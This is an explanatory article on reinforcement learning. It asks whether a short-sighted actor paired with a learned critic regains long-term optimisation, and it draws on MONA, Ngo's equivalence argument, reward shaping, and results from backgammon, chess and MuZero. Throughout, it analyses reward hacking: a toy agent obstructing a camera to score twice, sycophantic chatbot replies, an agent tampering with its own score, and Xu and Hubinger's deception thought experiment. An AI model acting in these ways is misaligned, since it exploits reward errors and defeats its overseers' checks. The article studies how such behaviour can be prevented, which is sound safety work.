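# Whether a learned critic restores long-term optimisation to a short-sighted AI agent

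## What are a short-sighted actor and a learned critic, and why combine them?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high numerical reward. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly this way, and AI companies now use RL to train language models that write code and carry out long tasks. Many RL systems learn both an actor (or policy), which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or an action, often many steps ahead.

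Some AI safety researchers have proposed deliberately making the actor short-sighted. They argue that if training gives an actor credit only for the score of its next action, it has no reason to prepare now for a later reward, and many of the behaviours that worry them require such preparation. But a short-sighted actor is not much use for long tasks. An obvious remedy is to add a critic that scores each action by its expected long-term consequences. The worry is that the critic would bring back the behaviour that short-sightedness was meant to remove.

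### States, rewards and values

RL divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state $s$ (the position on a Go board, say, or the contents of a browser window), the actor picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state and sends back a reward $r$, which is a single number. A run from a starting state to a final one is an episode. What RL systems usually maximise is the return, the total reward from the present step onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, defines it as

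$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The return can also be written more briefly as $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, which is the current reward plus the discounted return from the next step. Most of what follows about critics uses this form.

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent slightly prefers the quicker route. One can also read $\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction lasts another step. On that reading, $\gamma = 0.95$ means an effective horizon of about 20 steps, which is two seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, and the standard term for such an agent is "myopic".

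Three more quantities measure how good a situation or an action is. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all possible outcomes when the actor $\pi$ chooses the actions.

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s]$$
$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a]$$
$$\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The state value $V$ is the expected return from a state. The action value $Q$ is the expected return after taking a particular action in that state and then behaving as usual. The advantage, $Q - V$, is positive if the action is better than the actor's usual behaviour in that state and negative if it is worse. A critic is a learned estimate of any of these.

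A toy example from Murphy shows what the discount factor does to these numbers. Picture a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything. The best achievable $Q$ values are:

| Square | Up, γ = 0 | Down, γ = 0 | Up, γ = 0.9 | Down, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
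| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

At $\gamma = 0$, an agent reliably moves toward the reward only from the square next to it. From the other two squares both moves score zero, so the agent may leave at the top with nothing. With no discounting, the two moves from the middle square also tie, at 1, because the agent can always turn round later. In the columns for $\gamma = 0.9$, moving down has the higher value from every square, so an actor that only picks the larger number in its row goes straight to the reward. This is a simple example of pairing a one-step actor with a far-sighted critic, and with exact values such a pairing can match a far-sighted agent in general.

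### How a critic learns

Anyone can work out the values in the corridor from its rules, but in most real tasks nobody knows the rules well enough to do that, so the critic has to estimate the values from experience.

The Monte Carlo method waits for an episode to finish, adds up the return that actually followed each state, and moves the estimate some way towards it:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,]$$

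Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls the size of the correction. The target is unbiased but noisy, because each return adds up the results of many chance events. The method also cannot learn anything until the episode ends.

Temporal-difference learning does not wait. It takes one real reward and fills in the rest with the critic's own estimate for the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

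The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, $\delta_t$. The corridor shows why a critic can learn long-term values by correcting each guess towards a later one. Murphy follows a critic for $Q$ that starts with zeros everywhere and makes full-size corrections. In the first episode, it learns only that moving down from the bottom square is worth 1. In the second, moving down from the middle square leads to a square now worth 1, so that move gets 0.9. In the third, moving down from the top square gets 0.81. Each update reaches only one step ahead, but after three episodes the critic has the correct value for a move whose payoff is three moves away.

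Training a critic on its own estimates introduces bias, because early estimates are wrong and later ones build on them. With neural networks, training can even diverge. Practical systems often compromise by adding up several real rewards before using the critic's estimate for the rest.

Both methods yield an outcome-trained critic, one that has learned from rewards actually received. Foresight could also come from an overseer (the person, model or process that scores the actor's actions) judging how useful an action looks before seeing what it leads to. Such a score is called foresight approval.

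*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, presents Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning as the basis of modern methods, including PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training language models. But learned critics are least accurate when the outcome is many steps away. An actor needs its critic to rank actions correctly, which is harder than predicting roughly how an episode will go. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested a standard PPO critic on language agents in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The critic ranked pairs of actions correctly less often when more steps remained, and its accuracy was close to chance in the third of decision points furthest from the end. Its errors also shrank early in training and then grew again, so more training alone did not fix the problem.

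### Three ways to join an actor and a critic

In an actor-critic method, the critic supplies the training signal. After each action, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ and makes that action more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative. Abram Demski's 2019 essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains why this helps. An agent may take the decisive action at time 12 but see the payoff only at time 32, and the reward alone doesn't show which action earned it. A good running estimate of total future reward solves this problem, because the estimate rises after a good action and drops after a bad one. When training ends, the designers can discard the critic, since its long-term estimates have already shaped the actor's parameters.

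This arrangement is a standard form of ordinary RL, which credits earlier actions for the later rewards they lead to. In its simplest version, the actor's update for each action uses one number, computed for that step alone, that already includes the critic's estimate of future reward. So "a one-step actor with a far-sighted critic" can describe the same ordinary RL that the safety proposals set out to replace.

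Alternatively, the critic can stay in the running system and score candidate actions at the moment of decision:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

The actor here may be simple, such as a rule that tries every legal move or a language model that proposes a few next steps for the critic to rank. Changing the critic changes behaviour immediately, without retraining the actor. If the critic estimates only state values, the system must also predict one step ahead. It then picks the action with the highest $R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, which is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state.

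The remaining design extends that prediction. A world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, lets the system try out short sequences of actions in simulation. Since it cannot simulate to the end of the task, it stops after $d$ further steps and puts the critic's estimate in place of everything beyond:

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+d}} \ \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^d r_{t+d} + \gamma^{d+1} V(s_{t+d+1}) \,\big]$$

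The system carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that mastered chess, shogi and Go, does the same but searches a tree of possible moves instead of single sequences. As Murphy describes it, one network output suggests which moves are worth searching, which keeps the tree narrow, and another estimates who will win from a given position, which keeps it shallow. AlphaZero was given the rules of each game, while its successor MuZero also learned its own world model. In these systems, search and the critic both provide foresight, and a designer can shift the balance between them by changing $d$.

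### Three meanings of "myopic"

People who call an agent myopic may mean any of three things, and adding a critic does not affect them equally.

Myopic training is a fact about the learning process: each action gets reinforcement only from the score for that step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind proposal for training of this kind, write the objective as

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi\, r(s_i,\pi(s_i))$$

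where ordinary RL would add the expected sum of later rewards. The formula puts no limit on what goes into $r$. If the score includes a critic's estimate of the next hundred steps, the training is still myopic to the letter.

A system has a one-step objective at decision time if it takes whichever action scores highest now, however it was trained. The corridor walker with the $\gamma = 0.9$ table has such an objective, although the learning that produced the table was not myopic. Conversely, a search that looks twenty steps ahead could use an actor whose training was entirely myopic.

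Myopic cognition is decision-making inside the actor that does not choose actions for their long-term consequences, however the actor was trained. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger's 2021 essay *Open Problems with Myopia* concedes that nobody has yet defined it precisely, but distinguishes it from myopic training, which might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it. Suppose an actor learns chess from a grandmaster's immediate opinion of each move, with $\gamma = 0$. A good way to predict that opinion is to work out where the game is heading, perhaps ten moves on, so myopic training could produce computation that is not myopic. Farquhar and colleagues accept a milder version of this point, noting that language models are trained to predict one token at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs.

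### The safety claim and the suspicion

As a safety measure, myopia mainly targets reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward in a way its designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a single-step reward hack, one undesired action gets a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief and the user rates the answer highly. A multi-step reward hack is an undesired strategy that earns a high return and includes at least two steps that are necessary together but insufficient individually. In one of their test environments, a small grid world with blocks and a camera, the designers want the agent to score with only one block, but it can hack the reward by obstructing the camera and then scoring twice.

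Multi-step hacks are the more troubling kind because an early step can spoil the evaluation of later ones, and because long strategies can lead into situations that no human understands. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The reward in Go is exact, so a strategy that wins is good even if it baffles people. When the reward is only approximately right, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy is a discovery or exploits an error in the reward.

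Developers usually deal with a hack by noticing it and changing the reward, which does not help with hacks they miss. Myopic training is attractive because it does not require developers to notice the hack. If obstructing the camera gets no credit for the double score that comes later, training does not reinforce it. The claimed safety gain is that the agent has no reason to set up later rewards, even if it knows how to, because its objective does not include them.

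*Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same claim about deception with a thought experiment. An agent can press a button that gives it +1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that looks ahead refrains, while one with a discount factor of zero presses the button. Xu and Hubinger treat refraining as a stand-in for deceptive behaviour, since a system that pretends to behave well during training also gives up reward now for reward later. They do not think a zero discount factor guarantees that the agent will press, because an agent that expects its earlier selves to have reasoned as it does might refrain as a sort of bargain with them. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their own method. It does not prevent single-step hacks, and it removes an incentive without guaranteeing behaviour, because a model may have picked up inclinations elsewhere in its training.

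A one-step actor without a critic ignores the later benefits of steps that earn no immediate reward, like those in the corridor. Long tasks consist largely of such steps, such as reading the documentation before touching the code, so something has to estimate their value. MONA uses an overseer's advance judgement. The MONA paper predicts that this will reduce performance somewhat, because the agent will not learn excellent strategies that the overseer cannot appreciate. A critic trained on outcomes is not limited by the overseer's understanding, so it could come to value a move like AlphaGo's move 37 highly even if no expert would have approved it.

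The critic could equally come to put a high value on obstructing the camera. Suppose that in a few early episodes the agent gets in the camera's way by accident and then scores twice. Temporal-difference learning raises the value of states with an obstructed camera, and then of the action that obstructs it, just as it carried value up the corridor. A one-step actor that follows the critic's scores will now choose to obstruct the camera, though "deliberately" may not be the right word, since the actor only compares the scores of its immediate options.

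The button example works the same way. A critic that estimates returns across both episodes with a discount factor of 0.9 scores pressing at $1 - 0.9 \times 10 = -8$ and refraining at 0, so the actor refrains. The actor's objective still gives no weight to any later score. The critic learns only to predict, and Demski points out that a predictor gets its corrections directly from what it observes, without having to try actions of its own. Yet together they give up reward now for reward later, which the short-sighted design was supposed to prevent.

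## When does a one-step actor with a critic choose the same actions as a far-sighted agent?

A one-step actor always chooses the same actions as a far-sighted agent if its critic's values are exactly right for the best possible future behaviour. With any other critic, whether their choices match depends on whose future behaviour the values describe. A simplified version of the camera problem shows the difference.

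An agent has two boxes, and its designers want it to deliver one. At the start, it can either deliver one box, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or block the camera, which gives no reward. After blocking the camera, it can deliver one box for a reward of 1 or both for a reward of 2, and either choice ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. A one-step actor with no critic compares the immediate rewards of 1 and 0 at the start and delivers one box, as the designers intended.

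### Why one step is enough when the values are optimal

Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest expected return that any actor could achieve from state $s$. A plan from $s$ consists of an action now and some way of continuing from the next state $s'$. Whatever the action was, the best continuation from $s'$ is worth $V^*(s')$ by definition, so a search over whole plans reduces to a search over single actions:

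$$V^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V^*(s')\,\big]$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation. The quantity inside the maximum is the optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, which satisfies an equation of its own:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

Suppose an actor picks the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state and never looks further. Its first action maximises $Q^*$, so $V^*(s_0) = \mathbb{E}[r_0 + \gamma V^*(s_1)]$. Expanding $V^*(s_1)$ in the same way gives $\mathbb{E}[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 V^*(s_2)]$, and so on. The last term shrinks towards zero as the power of $\gamma$ grows, leaving the actor's own expected return, which therefore equals $V^*(s_0)$, the highest any agent can achieve.

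The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook describes $Q^*$ as a cache of the results of all the one-step searches an agent might need. An actor that has $Q^*$ can therefore choose optimal actions without knowing how its environment works.

In the camera example, the blocked state is worth 2, because the best action there is to deliver both boxes. Blocking is therefore worth $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ at the start, compared with 1 for delivering. Given these values, the one-step actor blocks the camera, and would do so for any discount factor above 0.5.

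Farquhar and colleagues prove the same result for MONA, where the actor maximises the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. Their Theorem B.3 assumes what they call ideal foresight, meaning that the approval for an action equals the expected optimal value of the state it leads to. One-step optimisation then yields an optimal policy. They offer this as an existence proof that short-sighted training need not reduce performance. But the policy is optimal for the reward the environment actually gives, including any mistakes in that reward. In the camera example, ideal foresight therefore produces the reward hack, and the safety gain is lost completely under the same condition that guarantees full capability.

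### Paying for progress in advance

Older work on reward shaping leads to the same conclusion. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, and it can go badly wrong. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point and collected the bonus on each lap.

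Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the bonus. Their remedy assigns every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent only for changes in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting, a bicycle that rides in a circle now pays back on one half of the lap what it earned on the other. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short argument for why these bonuses never change which policy is best. Added up over an episode of $T$ steps, with each bonus discounted, the intermediate potentials cancel:

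$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent does not choose its starting state, and the term for the final state approaches zero as the run gets longer if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

The potential can be any function of the state, including $V^*$. As Klassen shows, shaping subtracts the potential from every optimal value. With $\Phi = V^*$, the new optimal value of every state is zero, and the expected reward for an action becomes $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, the optimal advantage. In the camera example, $V^*$ is 1.8 at the start, 2 in the blocked state and 0 at the end, so the shaped rewards are:

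| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Deliver | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1.8 = −0.8 |
| Start | Block the camera | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1.8 = 0 |
| Blocked | Deliver one | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |
| Blocked | Deliver both | 2 | 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 |

Blocking the camera now has the highest immediate reward of any action available at the start. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove more generally that if the highest reward available in every state is zero, then always taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ and one with $\gamma = 0.9$ have the same optimal policies, because the most reward either can expect from the future is always zero.

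Knox and colleagues think companies may already train chatbots this way. The developers of ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2 fitted a score to human judgements about which of two replies was better, then trained the model to maximise the score of each reply separately. This is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero between turns of a conversation. If people prefer one reply to another partly because of where it leaves the conversation, the fitted score approximates an optimal advantage, and the model loses nothing by ignoring later turns. Knox and colleagues' own experiments used small grid worlds with artificial preferences, so this account of chatbots remains an interpretation.

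Their grid worlds also show that small errors in the advantage function can break the equivalence. They fitted an advantage function to preferences and used it both as a score for a one-step actor and as a reward for a far-sighted agent. With an exact advantage function, the two behave identically. With a fitted one, the highest score in a state may be slightly above or below zero. This doesn't affect the one-step actor, which only compares actions within a state, but the far-sighted agent adds these errors up. If they total more than zero around some loop, it can go round forever, as the bicycle did.

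The same point applies to MONA's approval, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a kind of reward shaping. Their formula adds the value of the next state without subtracting the value of the current one. The missing term makes no difference to a one-step actor because it is the same for every action. A far-sighted agent given the same sum as its reward would count future rewards more than once.

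### Turning any score back into a reward

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020. Starting from the Bellman result, Ngo compares an agent trained by ordinary RL on a reward $R$ with one trained myopically, whose actions are each scored by the optimal action value $Q^*$ for the same $R$. Both do well by estimating $Q^*$ accurately, and if both learn a table of action values, the tables converge to the same numbers. If working out how to reach distant rewards helps the ordinary agent, it also helps the myopic one, because it shows which actions will score well. On this view, myopic training provides no inherent protection against long-term plans.

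The myopic learner learns more easily because it copies a fixed target, while the ordinary learner has to discover which actions led to which rewards. Knox and colleagues found that even far-sighted learners in their grid worlds learned faster from the optimal advantage than from the original reward. Ngo's equivalence concerns the behaviour that training ultimately rewards, and it does not establish whether agents that behave alike also reason alike.

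Ngo then runs the argument backwards. Let $M(s,a)$ be any approval function at all, whether it comes from a person, a neural network or a list of random numbers. Define a reward by

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

To see what this reward does, substitute it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for action values, with $M$ in the place of $Q^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')\,\big] = M(s,a)$$

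The two maximum terms cancel, so $M$ satisfies the equation. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that no other function does, for a version of this reward that averages over the possible next states. Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any two functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$. If both functions are solutions, applying it leaves them unchanged, so for $\gamma$ below 1 they must be equal. $M$ is therefore the optimal action-value function for $R$, and the one-step actor that follows $M$ is an optimal far-sighted agent for that reward.

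*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) treats each token a language model produces as an action that leads to exactly one next state, the text so far plus that token. Because the text only grows, no state recurs, and one can recover the reward at every step from the optimal $Q$-function by working backwards from the last token. Each reward function therefore corresponds to exactly one optimal $Q$-function. For actions with uncertain results, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a $Q$-function determines the expected reward of each action, but not how that reward is spread over the possible next states.

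In the camera example, the formula recovers the original rewards from $Q^*$. For blocking the camera, it gives $1.8 - 0.9 \times 2 = 0$. Actions that end the episode have no next-state value to subtract, so their recovered rewards equal their $Q^*$ values, which are 1 for delivering at the start and 2 for delivering both boxes.

The inverse needs a reward that may depend on the action itself. Suppose an overseer prefers a polite request to a rude one even when both leave the world in the same state. No reward based only on the states reached could reproduce that preference. Many worries about far-sighted agents concern agents that care about outcomes, and the formula may not yield an agent of that kind.

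### Values that describe someone else's behaviour

So far the critic has supplied $V^*$, which assumes optimal behaviour from the next state on. A critic can also estimate the value of following a worse policy, which may be much lower. Sutton and Barto give the example of a grid in which every move from one special square gives a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, that square has a value of 24.4 for an agent that acts optimally but only 8.8 for one that moves at random and often bumps into the edge.

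Suppose the camera critic describes an overseer who would deliver one box whatever the state of the camera. For this overseer, the blocked state is worth 1, and blocking is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ at the start. Here are the comparisons that the actor makes with each critic:

| Critic | Deliver | Block the camera | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | Deliver |
| Optimal values, $Q^*$ | 1 | 1.8 | Block |
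| Values of an overseer who delivers once | 1 | 0.9 | Deliver |

The actor follows the same rule in every row. Two of the critics look ahead equally far and differ only in what they assume will happen after the camera is blocked.

Theorem B.4 in the MONA paper says how well an actor does with values of this kind. Let $\pi$ be an expert policy, and let $\pi'$ be the one-step actor that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state under $\pi$. Then $\pi'$ achieves at least as high an expected return as the expert from every state. The proof uses a standard result called the policy improvement theorem. Switching to the actor's choice for one step, and following the expert afterwards, cannot lower the return, since the expert's own action was among the options. The same reasoning applies at the next state, and the next:

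$$V_\pi(s) \le \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V_\pi(s')\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma r' + \gamma^2 V_\pi(s'')\big] \le \dots \le V_{\pi'}(s)$$

Farquhar and colleagues call this one step of improvement on the expert, which an agent that only imitates the expert doesn't get. This is why they think MONA could exceed human performance.

The theorem measures improvement by the environment's reward, so an improvement can be a hack, as the camera example shows. At the start, the actor and overseer both deliver and earn 1. If the camera is already blocked, however, the overseer would still deliver one box, while the actor would deliver both because that earns 2 now instead of 1. This is a one-step improvement in reward, but the designers would consider it a hack. The overseer's critic removes the actor's reason to block the camera, but the actor will still exploit a camera that is blocked for some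 other reason. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could reach the set-up for a hack by accident and then need few steps to exploit it, but they consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks.

Ngo's formula can also be used to recover the reward implied by the overseer's critic. The actor scores blocking at 0.9, and the best score in the blocked state is 2, so the recovered reward for blocking is $0.9 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.9$. The one-step actor thus behaves like a far-sighted agent with a penalty of 0.9 for blocking the camera. Nobody had to anticipate the hack to set this penalty, which comes from the difference between what the overseer would do with a blocked camera and what the designers' reward would favour. The equivalent far-sighted agent therefore has a safer reward than the one the designers wrote down.

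Either of two small changes would undo this. One is to let the actor optimise over two steps before it uses the overseer's values. The actor's own optimisation then covers both blocking and delivering both boxes, which is worth 1.8, so the critic's value for the blocked state no longer matters. The other is to keep the one-step actor but update the critic to evaluate the trained actor instead of the overseer. The trained actor would deliver both boxes from the blocked state, so that state is now worth 2, blocking is worth 1.8, and the next actor blocks. Repeating this cycle of evaluation and improvement is a standard RL algorithm called policy iteration, and in a finite problem it ends at an optimal policy. Each round looks only one step beyond the last critic, but the foresight accumulates in the critic over successive rounds.

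The MONA experiments confirm the effect of the longer horizon. Farquhar and colleagues computed the foresight in a grid world from a policy that does what the designers want, then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Agents with long enough horizons learned to block the camera, but the one-step agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the released results for a version with a neural network, in which ordinary RL ended with a reward-hacking rate of 91.5% and MONA with exact approval ended at zero. MONA with exact approval also did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

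The results of optimising over an intermediate horizon do not always fall between those of the shortest and longest horizons. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which optimising one step ahead happens to give a total reward of 91, while optimising two steps ahead gives −91. Because of such cases, they cannot prove a simple rule that shorter horizons exclude a certain class of hacks, although they still expect the pattern to hold in realistic tasks.

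### What the equivalence assumes

A one-step actor matches an optimal far-sighted agent only if its values are accurate enough to rank the best action first in every state it reaches. Exact values are rarely available. Sutton and Barto note that backgammon, whose rules are fully known, has about $10^{20}$ states, and that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. The larger the gap between the best action and the others, the larger the errors the critic can make without changing the actor's choice. With $Q^*$, blocking the camera leads by 0.8. With the overseer's values, delivering leads by only 0.1, and a critic that rated the blocked state at 1.2 instead of 1 would make the actor choose the hack. The lead is small because this overseer doesn't object to blocking the camera and rates it lower only because it wastes a step. At a discount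 factor of 0.99, the lead would shrink to 0.01. An overseer who disapproved of blocking could rate it much lower, but the scores would then no longer be plain predictions of return.

The derivation also assumes that the actor and critic observe the full state, meaning everything about the present that affects what can happen next. Suppose the critic's input doesn't show whether the camera is blocked. The critic must then give the same value to the start and the blocked state, whose optimal values are 1.8 and 2. That difference is too small to change the actor's choices here, but the actor may choose differently from the far-sighted agent where a hidden condition matters more. Real agents often don't observe the full state. For example, a language model operating a computer receives only text and images, which may leave out much of what matters for its task.

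Finally, the equations treat the scores as fixed functions that the agent cannot alter, and Ngo limits the equivalence to that case. If an agent can raise its own score at certain later steps, the two designs behave differently. A one-step learner may learn to tamper with its score when it gets the chance but, unlike an agent trained by ordinary RL, it has no systematic reason to seek that chance. This advantage disappears if the critic learns from the altered scores. Ngo gives the advantage little weight and doubts that an agent would discover by chance how to rewrite its training code.

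### Optimal for some reward, but which one?

Ngo's inverse can convert any scoring rule into a reward for which an actor that always takes the highest-scoring action is a perfect long-term optimiser. This works even if the scores are random numbers assigned to each action in each state, and there is no reason to expect an actor following random scores to gather resources or deceive anyone. A simpler construction gives a reward of 1 for whatever a given policy does and 0 for anything else, so every policy, including a harmless one, is optimal for some reward. We therefore can't tell whether a one-step actor is dangerous just from a proof that it is equivalent to some far-sighted agent.

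The forward direction is more worrying because it specifies which reward the actor will pursue. If a critic's values approach $Q^*$ for a reward that doubles when the camera is blocked, the actor will block the camera. To judge a particular design, we need to know how the critic's scores were produced.

Ngo answers the objection by arguing that most harmless scoring rules are useless. To train a capable agent for long tasks, the overseer has to score actions by their consequences. For example, an agent that gathers berries might receive a reward for each berry, or an approval score for each action based on how many berries the overseer expects that action to yield. If the overseer predicts correctly, acquiring more land and tools is worthwhile under both.

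Defenders of myopic training reply that an overseer can withhold approval from a step that looks like a grab for power, and that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in a reward. The camera example partly supports the second claim. If the overseer wrongly approves of delivering both boxes and scores it at 2, the one-step actor still compares 1 with 0.9 at the start, because its training doesn't carry the mistaken 2 back to the earlier decision. Ordinary RL would, making blocking worth 1.8.

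Ngo counters that an overseer's mistakes are not independent of one another. An overseer who sees nothing wrong with a double delivery, and who predicts at the start that blocking the camera will lead to one, would directly score blocking at 1.8. The overseer's own forecast would then bring the error into the first decision, even without RL. On this argument, the one-step actor is protected only if the overseer doesn't foresee the hack, or foresees it and objects.

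## How much long-range ability have critics given to short-sighted actors in practice?

Exact values are rarely available, so one-step actors in practice rely on learned critics. With good critics, they have played backgammon almost as well as the world's best players and chess at grandmaster level against humans. Adding a few steps of search usually makes them stronger. They do badly when the critic had little useful experience to learn from.

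### Backgammon and chess

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes an early success, the backgammon program TD-Gammon. Its neural network estimated the expected result of any position, and on each turn the program played the legal move that led to the position with the best estimate. Deep search was impractical because each turn has 21 possible dice rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, which gives several hundred continuations, so the program relied on the network's estimates instead. The network learned through temporal-difference updates from games against itself, starting from random play. The best version without hand-designed inputs trained on 200,000 games.

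TD-Gammon 1.0, which had some hand-designed inputs, lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, or about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0, with much more training and a search two moves deep, lost 7 points over 38 games. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from search and how much from the extra training, but Tesauro expected a search three moves deep to remove many of the program's remaining errors, which were mostly technical mistakes in endgames.

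TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, more than the difference between many good and bad moves. It still ranked moves well because the positions it compared on any turn were very similar, so the errors in its estimates were similar and largely cancelled out.

Chess is a harder test, since a small change in a position can turn a win into a loss. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion values and would have taken one processor about 24 years. A 270-million-parameter network then learned to predict the values. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score. It never searches, so its foresight comes entirely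 from the searches Stockfish ran to produce the training data.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games that programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also ran a tournament between engines with and without search:

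| Source of values | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, copied by the 270M network | 2299 | 2711 | 95.4% | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The last row compares the network with the version of Stockfish it learned from. In every row, search adds 400 to 480 rating points, and a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about 91%. So these one-step actors solve most puzzles and beat nearly all humans, but they would lose heavily to an engine that combines similar values with search.

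Removing the critic instead weakens play less. Without search, AlphaZero's rating falls from 1992 to 1777 when it chooses moves with its policy network, which suggests moves directly. Leela's falls from 2418 to 2292. A later Leela network, BT4, plays at grandmaster level with its policy network alone, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). BT4 learned from self-play games in which the engine searched before moving, so the actor had already acquired the foresight in training.

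### Moving the search into training

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much search contributes at each stage of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a small board. In their scoring, an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%. Every version learned a value function, but the versions differed in when they could search more than one step ahead:

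| Deep search during training | Deep search after training | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions | No | 66.7% |
| Only to compute what the actor should learn | No | 68.5% |
| For both purposes | No | 90.3% |
| For both purposes | Yes | 100% |

The version in the first row had a far-sighted value function but always looked only one step ahead, and it scored less than half as much as MuZero. An actor trained with deep search throughout kept about 90% of MuZero's score even when it could no longer search, so most of the benefit of search came from the training it made possible. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, where search after training still helped considerably. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

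Hamrick and colleagues limited search during training to two steps and still got reasonable results in Go and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that seems to require careful planning. In several tasks, deeper search made little difference, and in a toy version of Pac-Man it made the actor worse.

### Values from random play

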